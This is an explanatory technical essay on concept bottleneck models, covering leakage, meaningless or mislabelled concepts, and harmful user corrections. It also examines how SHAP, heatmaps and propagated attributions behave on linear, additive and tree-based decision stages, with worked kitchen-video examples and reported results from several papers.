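A rule that uses a score called "knife visible" is equally easy to read whether the score responds to knives or to worktops. Good accuracy is weak evidence that the scores' names are right, because a system can classify well with names that mean nothing.

### A correct rule with meaningless names

Suppose a network turns a clip into two unnamed activations, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and its last layer computes

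2·a₁ − 1·a₂ = 6 − 1 = 5.

An engineer replaces the activations with two "concepts". One is their sum, 4, which the engineer calls "knife visible". The other is their difference, 2, which the engineer calls "chopping motion". Since a₁ is half of the sum plus half of the difference, and a₂ is half of the sum minus half of the difference, the same calculation becomes

0.5·knife + 1.5·motion = 2 + 3 = 5.

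The two rules give the same result for every clip, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish them. Someone reading the new rule would conclude that motion has three times the weight of the knife, although neither number is related to knives or motion.

Real systems usually have fewer concepts than activations. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that this trick often still works, because a network's activations tend to vary together. For example, if a network has three activations and the third always equals the sum of the first two, only two quantities vary, so two random weighted sums are enough to recover all three.

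In general, suppose the activations can be written as a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. Random concepts are K weighted sums of the activations with random weights, c = Pa. If K is at least m, then with probability 1

a = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here solves the K equations for the m unknowns. If the network's original last layer had weights W, a decision stage with weights WU(PU)⁺ on the random concepts produces exactly the same class scores.

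This proof assumes that the activations lie in a flat space, but real ones probably lie near a curved surface. A theorem partly covers that case. The number of random sums needed to preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. If those distances are preserved, a flexible enough decision stage could recover the information it needs.

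Schmalwasser and colleagues froze an image network, added random concepts and trained only a linear decision stage on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer. Systems with the same number of named concepts were only marginally more accurate. The names came from sources such as lists written by a language model and a labelled collection of objects and textures.

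The experiment does not show that the named concepts were meaningless, since correct concepts could reach the same accuracy. Short rules also make it harder to rebuild a class score from random concepts, because doing so generally takes at least m terms. But random concepts still did well in these tests, even though the decision stage was trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights, so such a penalty does not reliably prevent the problem.

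### Testing the names with the true rule

A better test is to apply a rule that is right by definition. If a class consists of red striped squares, a system with correct scores for "red", "striped" and "square" should recognise it without further training. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried this on Elements, a set of computer-generated images of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts are known. The task was to classify a single object, and guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

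The concept layer was trained on different pictures and different labels. The "true rule" in the table maps concepts to classes correctly, while the "learned classifier" is an ordinary decision stage trained on the scores.

| What the concept layer learned from | Concepts right | Learned classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images with several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
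| Images with at least one object that has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Pictures that look quite different, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors in the labels | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

CLIP and DINOv3 score how well an image matches a phrase, and Grounding DINO detects objects described in words. The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row because it could adapt to whatever the scores contained. A user would have had no warning that the "striped" score no longer measured stripes.

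The share of correct concepts is not a reliable warning either. With Grounding DINO's labels, the concept layer was right 85% of the time, but the true rule hardly beat guessing. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that misses the few that are present can still score highly. In the second row, only 70% of the concepts were right, but the directions the layer had learned were nearly correct, so the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was probably wrong.

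Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the shift from those to geometric shapes on a white background. It may well do better on ordinary photographs. The 4% is evidence that a learned classifier can hide a complete failure of the concepts, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Why some wrong labels do little harm

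The concept layer tolerated random errors in a quarter of its labels but not the errors of the three models. If a quarter of the labels for "striped" flip at random, 75% of the striped pictures still have the label, compared with 25% of the plain ones. Nothing else in the pictures predicts the mistakes, so stripes are still the best feature for the layer to learn.

Now take four photographs of water, two of which show a boat. A labelling model that marks "boat" whenever it detects water makes two mistakes, both in the same direction. Another model also makes two mistakes, but it misses one boat and invents another. If water is a feature with value 1 in all four photographs, the sum of

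(given label − true label) × feature

is 2 for the first model and 0 for the second. The first model's labels teach the concept layer to count water as evidence for a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a linear concept layer, training on the wrong labels leads to the same result as training on the right ones if this product averages zero for every feature and every concept.

Random flips do not quite meet that condition, because they lower the labels of striped pictures and raise those of plain ones. This pulls the scores towards the middle, but striped pictures still score higher than plain ones.

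Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two checks. One is for concept layers trained on a separate set of pictures, and rests on a known upper limit for a model's error on data unlike its training data. It trains a classifier to tell the activations for those pictures from the activations for the task's own images. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the two sets is

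2(1 − 2ε),

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of datasets from Elements, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy that the concept layer actually lost. The check needs no concept labels for the task, so an engineer could use it before relying on the names. It does not detect concepts that were badly learned in the first place.

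The other check follows from the analysis of label errors, and measures how strongly those errors correlate with the network's activations. It needs the true labels, which engineers who use machine-made labels usually don't have. It was also misleading on Elements. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this criterion its labels should be the best of the three, but the true rule worked far worse with them than with the others.

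### Scores that carry more than their names

Even an accurate concept score can contain information that its name does not mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the kitchen extractor gives "knife visible" a score of 0.95 when the knife is cutting a carrot, 0.85 when it is cutting bread and 0 when there is no knife. As a knife detector it is always right. But the rule

100·knife − 90

gives 5 for the carrot and −5 for the bread, so it identifies carrot-cutting using nothing but the "knife" score.

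*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image in its decimal places and still predict its concept perfectly. Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the scores improves the final answer.

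To measure the effect, they left some properties of the images off the list of concepts, then trained small networks to predict those properties from the true concepts, with and without the system's internal scores. For the bird photographs, the scores of a standard concept bottleneck model removed 3.8% of the total uncertainty about the omitted properties, beyond what the true concepts removed. The internal features of an ordinary network removed the same amount. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the figures were 18.5% for the bottleneck model and 19.8% for the ordinary network, so the bottleneck held back almost none of the extra information on either dataset.

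Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure for one concept at a time:

leakage = max(0, [I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer)).

Here I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the true concept gives 0.5 bits of information about the answer, the score gives 0.8 bits and H is 2 bits, the leakage is 0.3/2, or 0.15. A similar formula compares concepts with one another, to detect a "knife" score that also encodes "carrot". Both formulas can miss information that is contained only in a combination of several scores.

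### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Much of the evidence for concept bottleneck models comes from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined how far the concepts can account for the models' accuracy on CUB.

Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels. If most photographs of a species show red legs, a bird of that species is labelled as having red legs even when its legs are under water. The original annotations, which record what one person saw in each photograph, agree with the species labels only about 82% of the time, so a careful observer of each photograph could not achieve the 3.4% error rate that Koh and colleagues reported. A system could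 match every label by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without examining any of them in the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species from the original annotations, without the photographs. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas concept bottleneck models usually exceed 70%. Leakage does not explain the whole gap, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree that a network could legitimately use. But the gap is too large to credit to the concepts without further evidence.

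In some systems, the displayed scores give only part of the reason for an answer because the decision stage receives more information than the user sees. A concept embedding model, for example, shows the user one score per concept but passes a list of numbers for each concept to its decision stage. With species labels, such a model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a linear classifier fitted to the displayed scores identified 69.7%. With the original annotations, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A classifier fitted to the hidden lists recovered about three quarters of the difference in the first case and all of it in the second.

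In a standard concept bottleneck model, the scores themselves contained most of the extra information. A linear classifier got 69.0% from them, and still got 68.5% when every score was rounded to yes or no. Rounding would stop the knife score from encoding carrots, but it does not help when every photograph of a species has the same labels, because the pattern of 112 yeses and noes can still identify the species.

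To find out how this information enters the scores, the audit limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. Training used only the concept labels. The audit then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the species from the finished scores.

| Area behind each score | Concepts right (species labels) | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
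| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Most of the species information therefore came from features that need a wider view than one patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a bird's shape doesn't fit in a small patch, and changing the network to limit its view may have changed other things too. Saralajew and colleagues point out that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but the comparison is loose because the 42.8% comes from a system trained on species labels. The same design trained on the original annotations reached only 25.2%.

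Joint training restored the information. When the 33-pixel system also learned to identify the species, the accuracy achievable from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, but the share of correct concepts fell from 90% to 71%.

### What it costs to remove the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. All clips with a knife then get nearly the same knife score, whatever the knife is cutting.

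The next table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with one trained using the strongest version of this penalty. Leakage is the share of total uncertainty about the missing properties that the scores removed beyond what the true concepts removed.

| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects with controlled properties) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
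| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The MPI3D task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. The standard model was almost always right, but nearly all of that success came from information outside its concepts. The penalty worked completely on the two artificial datasets but barely at all on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy should not count against the method, because it shows the system stopped using information it was not supposed to have. This makes the penalty a good diagnostic tool, but a classifier that is wrong three times out of four is still not useful.

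Galliamov and colleagues report a less demanding fix, which is to penalize information about the image. For a jointly trained model on the bird photographs, the penalty cut a leakage score from 4.69 to 2.01, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. The leakage score fell in all six families of concept model they tested.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures differ. The score that fell from 4.69 to 2.01 measures how much information individual concept scores contain about other concepts, and a model may be able to lose that information and still name the species. It is also unclear whether the repair works as intended. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information about the image each model kept, and found that the standard model kept less than the versions trained to keep less. They suggest that the standard model discards useful information along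 with the rest.

Moreau and colleagues add their leakage formula to the training objective of a system that classifies news articles from their text and pictures. They square the difference instead of cutting it off at zero, so training also discourages scores that contain less information than the true concept. Because they had found that poorly detected concepts leak more, they also replace the linear decision stage with one that learns a curve for each concept, hoping to improve detection. But their "true" concepts are similarity scores from other models, so reducing leakage would not correct a systematic error in those scores.

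### The case for leakage

The steep losses on MPI3D and Shapes3D are closely related to the main argument of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Hardly any list of concepts is complete. A system that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales can either get the information some other way or perform badly. Since people seldom accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for an explanation, the paper argues that engineers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

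It calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the representation, R, contains everything about the answer Y that the image X reveals and the concepts C do not:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation means that a concept's information about the answer is stored only in the part that a user overwrites when correcting that concept. If the unnamed numbers also encode "knife", the correction leaves that copy in place, and the answer may not change.

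Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to encourage both. Training then also penalizes wrong answers given after every concept score is replaced with its true value. This encourages the decision stage to use the named scores, so the unnamed numbers only need to supply the information those scores lack.

The main demonstration uses CUB with only 22 concepts. The hybrid system uses 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concept scores and was trained with a strong intervention loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a system restricted to the concepts and trained by Koh and colleagues' independent method. Both systems predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid also did better when users supplied true concept values.

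Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two systems. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two concept-only systems that differ only in their random starting points. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0. The hybrid gives its largest weights to mostly the same concepts, but this does not establish that those concepts decide the answer, because five hundred small terms can outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy must also come from something other than the 22 concepts.

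The paper also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, no concept model can fully explain its predictions, so leaky models are no worse in this respect. This confuses explaining the system's answer with describing the bird. If a system uses only its concepts, its rule fully accounts for its answer, even a poor one, and is incomplete only as a description of the bird. A leaky system may use more information about the bird, but its readable rule explains only part of how it reached the answer. The leaky system may be a reasonable choice for a user who wants good answers and some control over them, but not for one who must give the complete reason for a decision.

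### Corrections that make the answer worse

With leakage, an accurate correction from a user can make the system's output wrong. In the example with bread, the knife score was 0.85 and the rule gave −5, so the system correctly did not report carrot-cutting. If a user confirms that a knife is visible by setting the score to 1, the rule gives 10 and the system wrongly reports carrot-cutting. This happens because the decision stage learned to use the score for something other than whether a knife is visible.

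To correct a concept, users also need a number to insert. In many systems the decision stage receives a score with no upper or lower limit, so no finite score represents certainty. Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that these values need not be typical of images with and without the concept. If only 3% of the images show a knife, the 95th percentile of even a good detector's scores belongs to an image without one. In their experiments, correcting several concepts could increase the errors of standard concept bottleneck models.

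*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, are not enough to prevent this, although they were meant to. It gives cases where localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but correcting a concept still makes the expected error much larger.

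A correction changes the concept scores but not the unnamed numbers, which can cause errors. Suppose the kitchen extractor often misses knives in blurry clips, and a hybrid system has learned to compensate by adding 2 to the rule's total when a clip is blurry. In one such clip, a knife lies beside a carrot and nobody is chopping. The scores are 0 for knife, 1 for carrot and 0 for motion, so the total is 0 + 1 + 0 − 3 + 2 = 0 and the system correctly reports nothing. When a user notices the knife and corrects its score to 1, the total rises to 2 and the system wrongly reports carrot-cutting, because the corrected score and the blur adjustment both count the knife.

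The intervention loss trains the system for the case in which a user has corrected every concept. People rarely check 50 concepts, so Verghese and colleagues studied what happens when only some have been corrected. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts for CUB, trained hybrid systems on each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting everything reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than if the user had corrected nothing. This was more common when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species.

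Their remedy is a second loss that penalises any increase in error after one more correction. If a correction raises the error from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.2, and if it lowers the error, there is no penalty. Adding this loss to the intervention loss reduced the share of orders with a harmful point from 91.2% to 51.4%. The worst increase along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

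Half of the orders still passed through a harmful point, but the percentages count any increase, however small. The increases were small even before the remedy. However, these increases are averages over many photographs, so a correction could do much more damage to the answer for a single bird.

Corrections can also help test whether the concept names mean anything. Galliamov and colleagues replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones and measured accuracy as users supplied more of the "true" values. For one of their penalised models, accuracy averaged over the whole process was 65.6% with the original concepts, 52.9% with 32 random ones and 30.5% with 64. A decision stage trained on random projections can match the ordinary accuracy of one trained on named concepts, but a user who supplies a random value gives the system no information about the bird.

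## What is gained by applying post-hoc tools to a system with a transparent decision stage?

SHAP adds little to a linear rule that people can already read. Post-hoc tools are more useful on the feature extractor, where a heatmap for one concept might show that the "knife visible" score depends mostly on a chopping board. If the decision stage is linear, a heatmap for the whole system is just the weighted sum of the concept heatmaps, including their errors.

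### SHAP on a linear or additive stage

In the kitchen example, the rule is 2·knife + 1·carrot + 3·motion − 3, and one clip scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the baseline is a set of ordinary kitchen clips with average scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. For a linear rule, the marginal version of SHAP gives each concept

weight × (score − average score).

The contributions are 1.2 for knife, 0.4 for carrot and 1.5 for motion. They add up to 3.1, the difference between this clip's result of 1.7 and the average result of −1.4. Anyone who has the rule and the three averages can calculate them by hand.

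Subtracting the average helps when a score hardly varies. If the rule also had a term 5·kitchen, and every clip scored about 0.98 for "kitchen visible", that term would be the largest in every clip but would explain almost none of the differences between them. SHAP would give it roughly zero, even though the score would still affect the result because its weight is 5.

SHAP values are in the units of the result, so they can also help compare decision stages whose concept scores have different scales. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used Integrated Gradients on the bird photographs to compare the concept attributions of a decision stage that received the true concepts with those of two concept bottleneck models. The squared correlation (R²) was 0.47 for the sequentially trained model and 0.24 for the jointly trained one. They conclude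 that these models do not use the concepts as intended. That may be right, but many of the 112 bird concepts occur together, so separately trained stages could also give them different weights and still classify equally well.

The theorem that attributions can be no better than guessing does not apply to linear rules, because it assumes a class of models whose slope can change away from the input. A linear rule has the same slope everywhere, so dividing the knife's attribution of 1.2 by its 0.6 rise above average recovers the weight of 2.

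An additive model replaces each weighted score with a curve, and a concept's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the clip's score minus the curve's average height over the baseline clips. Suppose the motion term is 12·motion·(1 − motion), which peaks at 0.5 because very fast movement suggests whisking. At a motion score of 0.7, the term is 2.52. If half the baseline clips score 0 and half score 0.4, the term's average is 1.44, so motion's SHAP value is +1.08. Although this value is positive, raising the motion score to 0.8 would lower the term to 1.92.

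The SHAP value alone is therefore no safer for a flexible additive model than for a neural network, because an additive model can contain the single-feature functions that Bilodeau and colleagues use as counterexamples. Being able to read the curve protects the user, because the curve shows that the term is falling at 0.7.

Additive models sometimes include terms that depend on two features. According to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), the Shapley values of any model are linear combinations of the terms in its additive decomposition. SHAP divides a joint term's value equally between its two features, so the SHAP values don't show that the features had to occur together, whereas the model has a separate term for the pair.

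SHAP does give new numbers when the user asks about the yes-or-no report instead of the total. For example, the three average scores can serve as a single baseline, with the output counted as 1 if the total is above zero. Switching the scores to their real values in every possible order then gives motion 2/3 of the credit, and knife and carrot 1/6 each. Knife and carrot get equal credit, although knife has twice the weight, because each matters only when it takes the total past zero before motion has switched to its real value.

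### SHAP on a decision tree

A decision tree's path already shows which features the tree tested for a given input. Suppose a tree outputs "cooking" if A is true, and otherwise outputs it only if B is true. In a clip where both are true, the tree tests A and stops. With a baseline where both are false, SHAP gives A and B 0.5 each, although the tree never tested B.

SHAP is right about the tree's outputs, since B would have been enough if A had been false. A tree that tested B first would have the same output for every input, so SHAP, which uses only outputs, can't distinguish the two trees. But someone who interpreted the 0.5 as B's part in this decision would be mistaken, and would have avoided the mistake by reading the path.

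Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a more striking example. Their tree has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it outputs 0. Feature 1 has no effect as long as the other three stay at 0, while changing any one of those three flips the output. But with all 16 possible inputs as the baseline, SHAP gives feature 1 the largest value, 0.17, and each of the others −0.12.

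Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features, 65,534 in all. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for at least one input. Across all pairs of function and input, this happened in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value of all in about 0.16%.

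*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones in two publicly available decision trees, so the problems are not limited to contrived functions.

SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output of 3/16 among the features, and feature 1 matters to that difference because the tree outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0. Marques-Silva and Huang instead define relevance by what guarantees the output for this input, so they go too far in concluding that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. If the tree is short enough to read, people can see what guarantees the output from the tree itself.

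### When there are too many rules to read

SHAP is more useful when each rule is readable but there are too many to take in. In *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2025) trained a random forest to recognise fishing vessels' activities from nine measurements of their movement. It was 97% accurate, but its 100 trees contained 9,939 different rules.

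One chart showed how often each range of each measurement appears in the rules for an activity, along with the measurement's average SHAP value. Distance from port appeared in many of the rules for "forward movement" but had a low SHAP value, so the number of rules was a poor guide to its influence. Another plot compared the SHAP values for trawling and forward movement. For one measurement of the path's direction, values below about 0.2 favoured trawling and values above 0.3 favoured forward movement.

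A user could not easily get this from thousands of overlapping rules. But the SHAP values summarise a model that nobody can read as a whole, so they have the same limits as they would for a neural network. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also removed 983 rules that were redundant, contradictory, inaccurate or implausible to an expert, so the displayed rules no longer exactly match the forest that made the predictions.

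### One heatmap for each concept

In the kitchen system, SHAP on the decision stage assigns 1.2 to the knife score but doesn't show what in the clip raised the score. A heatmap for the knife score might show this. If the heatmap tool is complete and uses the same baseline clips as SHAP, the attributions in the knife heatmap add up to 0.6, the amount by which this clip's knife score exceeds the average. The attributions in the carrot and motion heatmaps add up to 0.4 and 0.5.

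Suppose the heatmaps divide these amounts as follows. Each entry in the last column is the sum of the three attributions, each multiplied by its concept's weight in the rule.

| Region | Knife heatmap | Carrot heatmap | Motion heatmap | Contribution to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping board | 0.42 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| Hands | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Blade | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
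| Carrot | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3.10 |

The chopping board contributes 1.44 of the 3.1, more than any other region, although no concept is named after it. Someone who read only the rule would think the system had recognised a knife, a carrot and a chopping motion. If the board had the same effect by itself, it would raise the average result from −1.4 to 0.04, just enough for the system to report carrot-cutting.

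A heatmap for the whole system would give the board the same 1.44, because of the weighted-sum property. The separate heatmaps also show that 0.84 of this came through the knife score and 0.60 through the motion score, so an engineer would know which concepts need better training data.

Concept heatmaps can also reveal contributions that cancel. Suppose a hand resting on a knife raises the knife score by 0.3 and lowers the motion score by 0.2. If the decision stage gives these scores weights of 2 and 3, the hand's contribution to the result is 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0. The hand is therefore blank in the heatmap for the whole system, but the concept heatmaps show both effects.

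Separating the concepts does not make the heatmaps more faithful, though. If the knife heatmap overstates the board's share by 0.2, the combined heatmap overstates it by 0.4, unless an error in another concept offsets this. The extractor is still an opaque network, so its heatmaps can fail in all the ways that heatmaps for ordinary networks do.

In some networks, each position's contribution to a score can be calculated exactly from the last feature maps. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that many image networks average these maps over all positions and then apply a linear layer. Applying the linear layer at each position and then averaging gives the same score, and no baseline or sampling is needed. If a concept score is calculated this way from four positions with values of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.9 and the first position contributes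 exactly 0.5. The calculation is exact only for positions in the last feature maps, however, and each of these may depend on a large part of the photograph.

### Do concept scores depend on the right part of the image?

Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for single concepts on the bird photographs. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of their three tools highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The models had predicted these concepts correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. But the evidence is limited to example heatmaps, and Integrated Gradients can trace a bird's outline even for a network with random weights. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing tools may be poorly suited to concept models.

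Covering parts of the image avoids relying on a heatmap. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, compared how much a concept's score changed when they covered its own region and when they covered the region of an unrelated concept. A score that depends on the right region should change much more in the first case. They used simple drawings of triangles and squares, the bird photographs, and everyday scenes from the COCO dataset.

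| Images | Concept model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concepts without human labels | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the bird photographs, which part the researchers covered made little difference to the model's concept scores. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered, apparently from the head or body. The averages may understate the difference because they include concepts absent from the photograph, whose scores may be near zero both before and after a part is covered. Including those concepts doesn't explain why the standard model did so much better on the drawings.

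Even there, Raman and colleagues could completely reverse the standard model's concept score by using an optimiser to search for the most disruptive change outside a shape's own region. The position of one shape gave no information about the others in these drawings, so learning such a dependence would not have helped the network. But the search can produce images unlike anything a camera would record, so the covering test is more relevant to ordinary use.

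The bird labels may cause much of the trouble, since every photograph of a species has the same ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with computer-generated images of three playing cards. Each concept was a card, such as the four of clubs, and the model had to name the poker hand. When the cards varied freely, 70% to 80% of the positive attribution for most concepts fell on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what chance would give with three cards.

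In a second experiment, each type of hand always contained the same three cards. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only together. The network still got 99.99% of the concepts right, but most heatmaps no longer highlighted the right card. The labels were correct in both experiments, so this is good evidence that accurate labels are not enough to make the heatmaps highlight the right card. If two concepts always occur together, training gives the network no reason to distinguish them.

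The results on chest X-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues trained networks on 13 concepts, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and compared the heatmaps with regions that radiologists had outlined. When each X-ray was labelled separately, the heatmaps differed between concepts and often overlapped the right region. When all training images of a class had the same labels, the heatmaps for different concepts looked alike. But for every concept, less than 40% of the attribution on average fell inside the outlined regions, and the networks trained with separate labels did better on some concepts and worse on others.

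Furby and colleagues made the X-ray heatmaps with Guided Grad-CAM, whose output hardly changes when a network's weights are randomised. This weakens any claim about a single heatmap, but it matters less for the comparison between networks, because the same tool produced distinct heatmaps for one network and near-identical heatmaps for the other.

Saralajew and colleagues avoided heatmap tools by using the bird system that calculates each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. They could trace every score to its patch and check whether the patch was near the right part of the bird, meaning within a distance of 15% of the diagonal's length in a box drawn around the bird.

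| Part named by the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

With species labels, the system often predicted concepts for the body, wings and tail from the head. The head is a good guide to the species, and with these labels the species determines every concept. Labels for each photograph reduced the problem but did not remove it. The patch was near the right place for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Limiting each score to a small patch made the fault easy to see but did not correct it.

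They also blurred the part each concept refers to. In the patch system, trained on species labels, the concept score fell by 0.437 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. Most of this came from concepts about the head. In a concept embedding model, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than for a random area. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost nothing to explain the change.

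### Passing attributions through a chain of models

If the decision stage is not linear, it has no fixed weights by which to multiply the concept heatmaps. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend DeepSHAP to handle chains of neural networks, trees and linear models. For a two-stage system and a single baseline input, their method works as follows:

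1. Divide the change in the final result among the concept scores.
2. Divide each concept's share by the change in its score, which gives a multiplier for that concept.
3. Multiply each pixel's attribution for a concept by that concept's multiplier, and add up the results over all concepts.

If there are several baseline inputs, the method repeats this for each one and takes the average. At every stage, the attributions add up to the change in the final result. In the kitchen example, the multipliers are 1.2/0.6 = 2, 0.4/0.4 = 1 and 1.5/0.5 = 3. These equal the rule's weights, so the chopping board again gets 1.44.

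For other decision stages, the credit each part of the input gets can depend on which concepts the system uses between the input and the decision. Suppose the knife score is 1 whenever the blade is in view, the motion score is 1 only if both the blade and a hand are in view, and the decision stage multiplies the two scores. When both are in view, each concept gets 0.5 of the result. The knife's 0.5 goes entirely to the blade, and the motion's 0.5 is split evenly between the blade and the hand, so the blade gets 0.75 and the hand 0.25.

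SHAP applied directly to the whole system would give the blade and the hand 0.5 each, because the result is 1 only when both are in view. The method of Chen and colleagues would also give 0.5 each if the motion score depended only on the hand, even though this change would leave the system's output for every clip the same. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the same attributions for systems with the same outputs. The values 0.75 and 0.25 may be more useful to someone who wants to know how the evidence passed through the concepts, but they should not be presented as the Shapley values of the whole system.

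The method also misses some cancellations. If the blade raises the knife score by 0.3 and glare on the worktop lowers it by 0.3, the score does not change, so the multiplier is 0/0, which the method sets to zero. The blade and the glare then get no credit through the knife score. With the kitchen rule's actual weight, they would get 0.6 and −0.6.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network whose features went into a large set of decision trees. The combined model recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy. They removed the 10% of pixels with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured the change in the prediction. Their method did better than LIME and Kernel SHAP and about as well as a sampling method, and it ran roughly ten times as fast as the alternatives. These results support using the method as a fast approximation, but the experiment did not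 test whether the intermediate features meant anything, and a large set of trees is not readable.

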